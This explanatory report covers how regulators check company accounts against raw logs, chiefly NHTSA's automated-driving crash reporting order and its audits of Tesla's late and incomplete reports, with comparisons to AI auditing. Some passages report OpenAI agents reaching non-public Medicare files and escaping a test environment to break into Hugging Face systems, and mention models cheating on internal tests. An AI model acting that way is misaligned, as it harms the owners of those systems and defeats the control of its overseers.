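# Regulators' access to raw logs and data as a check on what companies say

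## What does it mean to check a company's account against raw records?

Safety regulators learn most of what they know about a technology from the company that makes it. Carmakers report crashes, nuclear operators report faults, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish the results of their own tests. A company account is what a company tells a regulator or the public about its product, an incident or a test. There is usually also a raw record, which is data that a machine, or a person at work, produced at the time of the event and before anyone summarised it for a regulator. Examples include video from a car's cameras, a control-room log and the transcript of an AI test. Checking the account means obtaining the raw record and seeing whether the account follows from it. Sometimes it does, and the company can then use the record as evidence against an accusation.

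### From the sensor to the press statement

An invented crash shows how much detail can be lost between the raw records and a company's account. A robotaxi, a self-driving taxi with nobody at the wheel, is turning right on a wet street at nine in the evening as a cyclist comes up on its right. The car brakes, releases the brake for most of a second, then brakes again and hits the bicycle's front wheel at 7 miles an hour. The cyclist falls, and an ambulance takes her to hospital.

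The car's own computer has the fullest record. Its cameras, radar and laser scanners captured the approach many times a second, and the driving software stored the label it gave each object. It classified one object as "cyclist", then "unknown object", then "cyclist" again, and the brake released while the label was "unknown object".

Telemetry, the data a vehicle sends to its maker over a network, is much smaller. The car uploads its speed and position, a hard-braking alert and a 30-second clip from two of its cameras, but the changing labels stay in the car.

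An employee on the night shift watches the clip and opens an internal ticket that reads "low-speed contact with cyclist, passenger unhurt." The next morning, an engineer pulls the full log from the car and adds "label dropped out, same fault as a ticket from March." The ticket omits nearly all the measurements in the log, but it shows that the company had seen this fault before, which no sensor recorded.

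The company then files a crash report. Under its Standing General Order, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, requires named companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. The company picks "Making Right Turn" from a menu and describes what happened in a free-text field called the narrative. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the published data, that field holds 4,000 characters. The company also ticks boxes to show that video and telemetry exist, but this doesn't send them to NHTSA. In the narrative, the company writes that the car was turning right, detected a cyclist, braked, and made contact at low speed, but it doesn't mention the dropped label or the March ticket.

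The even shorter press statement says that a company car had a minor collision with a cyclist after detecting her and braking, and that the company is cooperating with the authorities.

The car did detect the cyclist and brake, so nobody in this chain has lied. But a reader of the press statement would probably conclude that the crash was unavoidable or the cyclist's fault, while a reader of the engineer's line in the ticket would not.

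### False, selective or uninformed

The company's account in this invented example is selective, because every sentence is true but the omissions make it misleading. It would be false if the company had written that the car stopped before contact. It would be uninformed if the engineer had never pulled the log, because the company would then have honestly reported everything it knew.

A penalty for lying works well only against false accounts, and even then it depends on regulators detecting the lie. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets civil penalties of up to $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. A company that thinks it has a one in a hundred chance of being caught faces an expected fine of at most $1.4 million. If regulators have no record to compare with the company's statement, the chance may be even lower.

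Selective accounts are harder to punish than false ones. The order covers failures to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully", so a company can violate it without lying, but whether it has responded "fully" depends on what it was asked. The form, as NHTSA's guide describes it, has no field for whether the company had seen the same fault before.

A company that gives a wrong account because it doesn't know the facts has told no lie to punish. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI model that takes actions on computers by itself, got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that it reached non-public as well as public files. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI says its staff discovered this in mid-August, when they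 went back over past training runs and tests, and it told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. By that account, OpenAI could have denied the break-in in good faith for the first eight weeks. For most of the next four weeks it knew about the break-in but had not disclosed it, and a reporting deadline addresses that delay where a penalty for lying does not. The mid-August date comes from OpenAI, and the company's internal records are the obvious place to check it.

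Heavy penalties for false statements may even give a company a reason not to read its logs, since it can't knowingly contradict records it hasn't read. NHTSA has addressed part of this problem with an order under which the reporting deadline runs from when a company receives information about a crash from any source, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". The order helps only if some information reaches the company. Makers of complex systems also normally don't know everything their systems do. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a developer's internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never came up in controlled tests.

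### Six degrees of access

How many of these failures a regulator can catch depends on what it is allowed to examine. Its access can range from seeing only the company's own statements to measuring the product independently.

| Degree of access | Example | Cost to the company | Cost to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | A press release after a crash | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, plus the risk of believing it |
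| Structured report | A crash form with fixed questions | About two hours of staff time | 15 minutes' reading in most cases |
| Documents on request | A letter demanding the engineers' analysis of a braking fault | Searching, legal review, awkward disclosures | Knowing what to ask for, and reading what comes |
| Raw records on request | The video and sensor logs of one crash | Exporting files, removing personal data, exposing trade secrets | Storage, software and specialists who can read the files |
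| Standing access or presence on site | An inspector with a permanent desk at a nuclear plant | Constant exposure, and staff time for questions | Full-time salaries and training |
| The regulator's own measurement | A government laboratory running its own tests on an AI model | Giving outsiders use of the product | A laboratory, staff and computing power |

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates the burden of the agency's structured crash reports. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, each costing a company about $253 in labour. Its own analysts need about 15 minutes for three quarters of the reports and an average of two hours for the rest. The yearly total is roughly $2.4 million for all the companies together and $0.7 million for the agency. The agency's cost is small because it covers only screening. Fifteen minutes is enough to decide whether a crash deserves a closer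 look, but investigating it costs extra. NHTSA also warns users of its public data that different companies sometimes report the same crash with different values, and the forms alone can't settle which values are right.

Documents also show the company's reasoning, and in the invented crash they would reveal the March ticket, but they are weaker evidence of how a product behaves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that auditors with restricted access can give assurance about what a policy intends but not about whether it works. Logs, test materials and the model itself provide the strongest evidence, but the paper rates access to them as the highest security risk.

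The best available prices for the more intrusive checks are guesses about AI audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of leading AI companies. It estimates that a test of one system, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A longer audit, with samples of logs and interviews with staff, might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access might cost several million dollars a year. The paper describes these as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Under its scheme, auditors doing the cheapest audit take most company statements at face value. The $1 million audit can catch accounts that are uninformed because of negligence, or selective because the company cherry-picked favourable test results. Only continuous access begins to rule out deliberate concealment.

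More access does not always mean a better check. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than seeing further into the model. When the task was to detect a doctored record, in which a developer passed off the model's answer to a different input as the real one, the deeper view was decisive. The result suggests that access should match the question, but it is a poor guide to how much a real audit needs, because the audited models in both tasks were small classifiers built for the experiment.

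A regulator that takes its own measurements doesn't have to rely on a record made by the company. But it takes them after the event. A week on a test track might reproduce the dropped label, but it would not establish what the software did at nine o'clock on that wet evening.

### What the regulator may see and what the public may see

People often confuse these two questions in disputes about secrecy. NHTSA publishes most of each crash report, but its order lets companies claim three items as confidential business information (CBI), material that a company asks an agency to withhold because disclosure would harm the company commercially. The items are the version of the automation software, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA's staff still read all three. The public may see a redaction mark, which shows only that the company has claimed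 confidentiality, whether or not the agency has accepted the claim. NHTSA also removes details that could identify people, such as the last six characters of a vehicle's identification number. In the invented crash, the regulator reads the whole narrative and the public reads perhaps half of it. Neither has the video, because nobody has asked for it yet.

A good reason for keeping something from competitors is not automatically a reason for keeping it from a regulator. Companies can reply that every extra reader is a possible leak. As Goyal and colleagues note, people have used even ordinary query access to extract training data and copy the abilities of leading models. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors read confidential material under tight security and publish a summary, with the full report going to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. This is probably the most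 workable arrangement, but the public must then trust the auditor instead of the company.

An inquiry can be limited both in what investigators see and in what they can publish. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

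### Models, evaluations and checkpoints

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the outputs improve, so nobody has to write them by hand. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training, and a developer may keep many checkpoints.

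An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give the model a hundred hacking exercises and count how many it completes. The published result may be a single percentage. The evaluation log is the full record of the prompts, outputs, commands the model issued to other software, settings, scores and failed runs.

A percentage of this kind applies only to one checkpoint under one set of conditions. The same checkpoint may behave quite differently if the standing instructions, filters or available tools change. Developers also keep research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can therefore be right about the flagship and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness" and observe that the favourable finding is then misleading, though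 not false. Selective crash reports mislead in the same way, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

### Why robotaxi permits are the comparison, and where it fails

Robotaxis have come onto the roads in stages. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) describes pilots within a small area, often with a safety driver or a remote human as fallback, followed by paid service under closer oversight, city by city. Proposals to license advanced AI are similar. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing. It also describes a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley that would tie licences to testing and incident reporting and let regulators audit applicants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA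 for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a scheme in which regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model, and demand more tests if the results fell short. In both fields, regulators would judge complex software using material that comes mostly from the applicant, so the robotaxi experience is worth studying.

An AI company's account can be hard to check because some failures have no outside witnesses. When a car hits a cyclist in the street, the cyclist, the passenger and the ambulance crew all know about it, and a shop's camera may have recorded it. NHTSA's form has boxes for how the company first heard of a crash, including from the police, the media or a complaint. An AI failure may have an outside witness too. In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, iTnews cites people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation who said OpenAI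 did not notice the intrusion until well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted. In the Medicare case, by contrast, the Australian government learned of the break-in from an OpenAI email. Other failures have no victim who could complain. If a model cheats on a test inside the company, or a developer uses a risky system only internally, the developer's logs are the only record outsiders could check.

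An AI evaluation is easier to check than the collision with the cyclist in one respect, because a developer that has kept the checkpoint, prompts and settings can repeat it. Brundage and colleagues include repeating a sample of the company's own tests among the methods for their second level of audit. Outputs vary by chance from run to run, so one mismatch proves little, but a reported result that never recurs over many runs needs explaining.

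## What must companies tell the US road-safety regulator about automated-driving crashes?

The company in the invented crash had to report the collision because NHTSA had named it in the Standing General Order. NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 under 49 U.S.C. 30166, a federal law that lets it order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The order binds only the 106 companies that NHTSA has named and served with it, including carmakers such as Ford, suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia, and operators of driverless vehicles such as May Mobility. Car owners and dealers have no duties under the order, and neither does a new company until NHTSA adds it.

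Carmakers sent NHTSA "early warning" reports before 2021. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, these arrived quarterly, covered a death only if someone had alleged a defect, and didn't identify cars with driving automation. A firm that operated self-driving cars without making them usually didn't have to report anything.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) only moved the form from a PDF to a website. The second amendment, in 2023, added questions on topics such as software versions. The third, issued on 24 April 2025, took effect on 16 June and runs until April 2028, three years after its issue.

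### Which crashes count

Companies must report more crashes for an automated driving system (ADS) than for a Level 2 system, because with an ADS no human is doing the driving. An ADS does all the driving within set conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise it.

| What happened | ADS | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
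| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| An air bag went off in any vehicle involved | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow truck took away any vehicle involved | Report within five days | No report |
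| None of the above, but property damage probably exceeded $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The five days are calendar days, counted from when the company learns of the crash. In the invented collision, the car struck a cyclist and she went to hospital. Either fact alone would require a five-day report.

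A company may have to report a crash even if its automated car touched nothing, because the order covers a vehicle that "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's impact. This could apply if a robotaxi brakes hard for no reason and a van behind it swerves into a parked car.

The system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. An attempt to switch the system on counts, even if it failed. At 60 miles an hour a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so the window includes some crashes for which the driver alone was responsible. It also includes crashes in which the driver grabs the wheel ten seconds before impact because the car is heading for a barrier. The wide window is probably worthwhile, because NHTSA can dismiss an irrelevant report in minutes but may never hear of a crash outside it.

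### What it means to have "notice"

The order defines notice of a crash broadly, to include vehicle data, a customer's phone call, a newspaper story or a lawsuit. An unverified allegation that someone went to hospital is enough to trigger the five-day rule. NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and it accepts that some will be wrong.

The definition covers many sources, but it doesn't require a company to have any of them. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests cars, gave NHTSA the example of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of a crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, after a month, when it was contacted by investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Ford had programmes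 that collected telemetry to evaluate its system, but the NTSB found that the company had never designed them to transmit crash data or to meet the order's requirements. On that account, Ford's five days to report each crash did not start until it learned of the crash.

Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able to receive data from their cars to be required to identify crashes involving those cars. NHTSA kept the definition as it was, pointing out that it covers information from any source, not only telemetry. This doesn't answer the objection, because in the Ford cases the company received no information about the crashes from any source for weeks.

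The gap also distorts the published counts. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns that a carmaker with good telemetry may report more crashes than its rivals because it learns of more of them. A low count can therefore mean either that a system is safe or that the company doesn't hear about many of its crashes.

### A form that lists the records

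The boxes on the form show NHTSA which raw records it could ask for, but they don't contain any of the vehicle's data. One set, "source", shows how the company first heard of the crash. Another, "data availability", shows whether there is video, telemetry, a police report or data from the car's event data recorder, a device that stores measurements such as speed and braking from the moments around a crash.

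These boxes allow a few simple checks. For example, if a company says that telemetry alerted it to a crash but also ticks "no data", an analyst can ask it to explain the discrepancy. An empty box is much less informative. NHTSA explains in its guide to the form that a blank beside "video" means only that the company hasn't reported having video. The order itself doesn't require companies to preserve the records they list, which is one reason for NHTSA to ask for them promptly.

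A first report may be incomplete, since a company only has to give the information it has when the report is due. If it later receives materially new information about a crash in the five-day category, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. The requirement covers nine fields, including the severity of any injury, whether the automation was engaged, data availability and the narrative. NHTSA expects updates to about 9% of five-day reports on Level 2 crashes and 4% of those on ADS crashes, where the cars usually record more data. Companies don't have to update reports on crashes in the monthly category.

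In the invented crash, the engineer found in the car's log that the software had lost track of the cyclist. If she had opened the log a week after the company filed its report, her finding would arguably have counted as materially new information for the narrative under the update rule. But the order did not require her to open it. NHTSA states on its web page that companies needn't take further steps to gather details, so a company can comply fully while knowing very little about the crash.

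NHTSA uses the reports to decide what to examine more closely. It can inspect the vehicle and the site, or send an information request, which is a letter demanding answers and documents under its statutory powers. It can also open a defect investigation, which may end in a recall.

### What a missing report can cost

The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. At that daily rate, a company that failed to file one report would reach the cap after about 5,000 days, or more than 13 years. A company with 100 missing reports would reach it in about 50 days if NHTSA treated each as a separate violation.

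For one concealed crash, the daily rate matters far more than the cap. A report that is a year late could bring a fine of up to $10.2 million, which is a lot for a start-up but little for a large carmaker. An advantage of the daily rate is that the possible fine grows for as long as the company stays silent. NHTSA can also refer a company to the Justice Department, which can sue to compel an answer.

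### What NHTSA stopped asking for in 2025

The third amendment cut back the order's requirements. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, as saying that this change and a wider exemption scheme would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process".

Some of the cuts to the reporting requirements probably did little harm. Until 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and ten days to follow up. They complained that this kept staff on call through weekends and holidays. NHTSA conceded that its own follow-up often began several days later, and that most companies contacted it directly about the worst crashes anyway.

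Other cuts removed information. Companies no longer have to report a crash in which a Level 2 car hits a barrier and is towed away, unless an air bag went off or the crash meets another of the five-day criteria. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) singled out this change. The organisation was glad that the order had survived, after reports that a presidential transition team wanted to abolish it, but objected that NHTSA had narrowed the duties without doing anything about companies that under-report. NHTSA also introduced the $1,000 threshold for ADS crashes, which companies previously had to report whatever the damage.

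Two of the changes also made the reports harder to check. Companies used to file a monthly report even when they had no crashes, so a company hiding crashes would have had to make a dated false statement. Now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes, may not know about them, or may be hiding them. The old order also made several companies report the same crash, for instance the software developer and the car's operator. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information, which that company can't easily judge without seeing the first report. NHTSA found that duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion, but they did give it two accounts to compare.

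NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down 39% from 31,319. Eliminated duties account for 5,639 of the hours saved. Part of the rest comes from NHTSA's expectation that experienced companies will work faster, so the fall in hours overstates the fall in information reported. The remaining burden averages about 175 hours for each of the 110 companies NHTSA expects the order to cover, or a little over a month of one person's full-time work.

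### Miles, fleets and near misses

No version of the order has required companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. Without these figures, known as exposure data, nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. For example, a company with 20 crashes in 1 million miles has four times the crash rate of a company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles.

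The order also doesn't require companies to report near misses. If the cyclist in the invented crash had swerved out of the way, the company would not have had to report the same software fault, and NHTSA would have had to learn of it from a complaint or the news. Companies don't have to report a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, either.

In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect both kinds of information. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they asked for miles driven, the number of vehicles deployed, and the data and methods behind any safety statistic that a company advertises. They also asked for reports of traffic violations, sudden stops and interference with emergency vehicles. Their main example was Tesla, whose executives had claimed that a car using FSD was ten times safer than one with a human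 driver. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, the senators objected that Tesla had compared its air-bag crashes with national figures for tow-away crashes, a broader category, and that it counted a crash only if FSD had been active within five seconds of it. The federal reports can't show whether Tesla's claim is right, because they don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

NHTSA had turned down similar requests three weeks earlier, in its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It called the order "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said the order was not currently meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. NHTSA said that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden, and that it could ask for mileage in an investigation. It said near-miss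 reports would add to the burden too.

The argument that reporting would burden companies is much stronger for near misses than for miles. A crash involves physical contact, and NHTSA defends its definition of a crash by saying it leaves companies few judgement calls. Someone would have to decide how close counts as a near miss, and companies might well decide differently. Total mileage is one number per fleet, and a robotaxi operator presumably has it already. Makers of Level 2 cars would find mileage harder to report, since some can't tell how far their customers drive with the system switched on.

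### The 2026 renewal

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information from companies on this scale. NHTSA last received approval in March 2023, for three years. In March 2026, NHTSA opened the renewal to comment and received fourteen comments, four of them from one person. Most supported keeping the order but asked for changes, none of which NHTSA made.

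Carmakers asked for the largest cuts. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, exclude minor damage, shorten the 30-second window to the five seconds used in Europe, and allow five business days for reporting. It also argued that NHTSA had underestimated the work. Companies have to review every crash they hear about to find the reportable ones, and under the older early-warning rules they submitted about 18,000 claims and notices a year. The argument has some merit, because NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report covers only compiling and submitting it. If companies spent 15 minutes screening each of 18,000 notices, that would take another 4,500 hours, adding nearly a quarter to NHTSA's total. The screening work will probably grow, since the Alliance says that roughly half of new cars in the 2025 model year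 offered a form of Level 2 steering assistance.

NHTSA kept Level 2 systems in the order because reports on them had informed "numerous" investigations. It kept the 30-second window to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control. It also did not change its estimate of the hours that reporting takes.

The Alliance complains that data without mileage are of limited use for analysis, and gives this as a reason to doubt the order's value. The senators see the same weakness but want companies to report mileage. The Alliance's list of recommended changes doesn't include mileage reporting.

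State officials and safety researchers were more concerned with what outsiders can see and check. NHTSA lists the Virginia and Texas transport departments and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, among those who raised problems with redactions or with verifying the public reports. Consumer Reports argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. The senators asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact so much. NHTSA told the commenters that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information to third parties, including state governments, but that it will keep reviewing what companies have marked as confidential.

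A state that wants the full narrative of a robotaxi crash has to get it from the company, usually through its own reporting rule. But NHTSA's stated policy is to replace the "onerous patchwork" of state rules with federal ones, and the Alliance wants a national system that prohibits separate state and local reporting. If they succeeded, a state could have only the redacted file that anyone can download.

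Some commenters asked for independent verification of the reports. NHTSA refused, saying that verification would delay urgent information and add to the burden, and that it already compares the reports with police records, media stories and complaints. Delay is a good argument against verifying reports before companies file them, but checking a sample against video and logs a few months later would delay nothing.

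It is unclear whether OMB has approved the renewal. In March 2026 NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection, and in May it asked to reinstate a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval lapsed in between. This could matter in a dispute because, under the Act, nobody has to answer a federal information collection that lacks a valid OMB number. NHTSA has carried on in the meantime, publishing reports up to 15 May 2026 on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page.

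NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation (RIN 2127-AM63). The carmakers want a regulation too, because NHTSA would have to consult the public before adopting it, but they want it to contain much less. The plan has been delayed. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, an undated law-firm alert from before the third amendment took effect, expected a proposal that November. NHTSA was still planning one in May 2026, and it is also unclear whether it has published one since.

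A separate rule might yet require companies to report mileage. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule, RIN 2127-AM99, on how to assess the performance of automated driving systems, and Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road. The planned assessment rule would include metrics to "predict and to track safety outcomes", and NHTSA would probably need to know how far each fleet drives to track those outcomes across fleets of different sizes.

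## What happened when Tesla's crash reports were late, incomplete or redacted?

NHTSA estimates that about 2.6 million Teslas fall under the Standing General Order. Nearly all are private cars with a Level 2 system, either Autopilot or the more capable FSD. Tesla has also run a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. Tesla's cars send it telemetry, so it should learn of many crashes without waiting for a phone call or a lawsuit. Even so, NHTSA has had to ask Tesla why some reports came months late and whether others are missing. Tesla has claimed confidentiality for much of its reply.

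### 123 late reports

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query (AQ25002), its standard process for checking whether a company has followed the law. In the opening notice, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), the agency said that Tesla had reported numerous crashes "several months or more" after they happened. The notice lists 123 such reports. For most of them, the order then in force gave Tesla one or five days to report after it received notice of the crash.

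Tesla told NHTSA that the delays came from a problem with its data collection, which it had since fixed. This could be a complete defence, because the deadline runs from when a company receives information. If a car's crash data never arrived and nobody else told Tesla about the crash, there was no deadline to miss. The defence fails for any crash that Tesla had heard about in another way, and it is much less persuasive if Tesla had long known that data weren't arriving.

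The pattern of filing is only weak evidence of why the reports were late. NHTSA says Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. A single batch would make sense if an engineer fixed a fault and found a backlog of reports. But the list contains several runs of consecutive report numbers, such as 9709 to 9715 and 10093 to 10098. If NHTSA numbers reports as they arrive, Tesla probably cleared a backlog more than once.

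NHTSA set out its questions in a letter on 25 September 2025, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), and sent a revised version on 10 October. The answers could support Tesla's explanation or undermine it.

| What NHTSA asked for in October | Answer that would support a data fault | Answer that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The date Tesla first had notice of each listed crash | Tesla learned of the crash just before it filed the report | A customer, employee or investigator had told Tesla months earlier |
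| Every outage since August 2021 that may have affected crash reporting, with its cause, dates and the reports affected | The late reports match the outages | Tesla's systems were working when the data should have arrived |
| Communication modules in the cars that may have failed, and the dates of Tesla's assessments of them | Tesla found the fault shortly before it filed the reports | Tesla had known about the fault for a year |
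| How Tesla treats complaints and lawsuits that its own data don't confirm | Tesla reports those crashes anyway | Tesla leaves them out |
| Whether Tesla has finished searching its "older data", and which data sources may still be incomplete | The search is finished and nothing is outstanding | More crashes remain unreported |

The date of first notice matters most, because it determines whether each report was legally late. Tesla had labelled the source of some crashes as "Data Privacy Request", "E-mail request for data", "Employee Verbal Notification" or "NTSB", and NHTSA asked what these labels meant. An employee who mentions a crash to a colleague may have given the company notice, regardless of whether the car transmitted any data. For crashes labelled "Internal Data Process Review", NHTSA asked what every relevant employee did to find the crash and when the first of them learned of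 it.

Outsiders can check some of these dates. A customer who emailed Tesla has a copy of the email, and the NTSB keeps its own correspondence. But if Tesla learned of a crash from telemetry alone, only its own systems would show when the data arrived. NHTSA asked Tesla for tables, explanations and all related documents, but didn't ask to inspect the systems themselves. It defined "document" broadly enough to include backup tapes. If Tesla withheld a document as legally privileged, it had to give NHTSA the document's date, subject, author and recipients.

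In its September letter, NHTSA said it had received information alleging that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or FSD engaged, and that Tesla might not have reported them. It therefore demanded a list of every reportable incident since August 2021 that Tesla had learned of through consumer claims and had not reported, including the owner's contact details and any lawsuit. In October NHTSA dropped this demand without giving a reason, and instead asked Tesla to explain its process for handling complaints and lawsuits. NHTSA could have compared the list with the complaints it already held, so replacing it with Tesla's description of its own process weakened this part of the audit.

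The October question does address a real danger, though. If Tesla drops complaints that don't match its telemetry, a fault that stops a car from reporting a crash can also lead Tesla to drop the owner's complaint, because its data seem to contradict the owner.

In October, NHTSA also cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people and asked Tesla why it had not reported the crash. Tesla blamed the crash on a drunk driver, and it may have a good reason for not reporting it, for instance that its data showed the driver assistance was off. But NHTSA's order doesn't let companies wait until they have verified the facts, so Tesla's answer should show whether it treats its own data as conclusive.

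Tesla sent what it called an initial response on 21 November 2025, the day it was due, and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential. NHTSA appears to have published neither a redacted version nor a decision closing the audit. More than a year after the audit began, outsiders can't tell whether a data fault explains all, some or none of the 123 reports.

### Crashes that Tesla could not reliably find

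NHTSA was already investigating how FSD performs in glare, fog and airborne dust. It had opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) in October 2024 based on four crash reports. FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added a "degradation detection system", software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), published on 18 March 2026, identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system had not recognised common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had not alerted the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a stage that often comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars,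 and NHTSA will also look at six more recent crashes.

NHTSA used Tesla's answers to identify additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD had either lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA gives crash-report numbers for only seven of the nine crashes and lists the manufacturer as its source for the other two. Those two may have been too minor for the order to cover, but NHTSA probably would not have known about them if it had relied on crash reports alone.

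In its answers, Tesla also described "internal data and labeling limitations" that prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes in which FSD was engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period, but doesn't estimate how many crashes are missing. A label is presumably a tag on a stored record, such as "FSD engaged". If the tag is absent or inconsistent, a search will miss the record. Repairing the flow of data from the cars would not solve this problem, because Tesla already has the data.

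Bad labels may affect Tesla's safety claims as well as its reports to NHTSA. Tesla advertises FSD as far safer than a human driver, a comparison that depends on counting the crashes that happened with FSD engaged. If Tesla missed some of those crashes but counted all the miles, its published FSD crash rate would be too low. Nobody outside the company can say whether this happened, or whether the effect was large enough to matter.

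The fatal crash was on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it 212 days later, on 27 June 2024. The order then in force required a report within one day of notice of a death. NHTSA has not said publicly when Tesla first received notice, so it is unclear whether the report was legally late. Report 13781-7181, one of the seven numbered reports in this investigation, is also on the list of 123 late reports, but NHTSA's notices don't show which crash it covers.

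The day after it reported the fatal crash, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The timing suggests that the crash, or the review that uncovered it, prompted the engineering work. If so, the seven months that passed before the report probably delayed the update. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

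### What NHTSA demanded in July 2026

NHTSA's next letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), contains 24 requests. One of them covers every crash in reduced visibility in which FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash until it ended. For each of these crashes NHTSA wants the available raw records, including:

- data from the event data recorder;
- logs from the car's internal network, over which its computers exchange messages about matters such as steering and braking;
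- video from the car, with and without annotations;
- a recreation of what the driver would have seen on the car's screen, and a rendering of the path that the software planned to follow.

Tesla must also give the number of visibility alerts during the drive, the time between the last alert and the crash, and the speed at impact. NHTSA could use this material to work out whether a driver had time to react, which it can rarely do from a short narrative. The agency may already have some of it, since the letter allows Tesla to point to documents it sent earlier.

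NHTSA also requested the emails, meeting notes, chat messages and engineering tickets that discuss a document called "Radar Saves Us", along with the test records behind it. Tesla had handed over the document earlier in the investigation, and NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title could mean that Tesla's engineers thought dropping radar was a mistake, but it could also be a joke or refer to one narrow function. The related records are the best way to find out.

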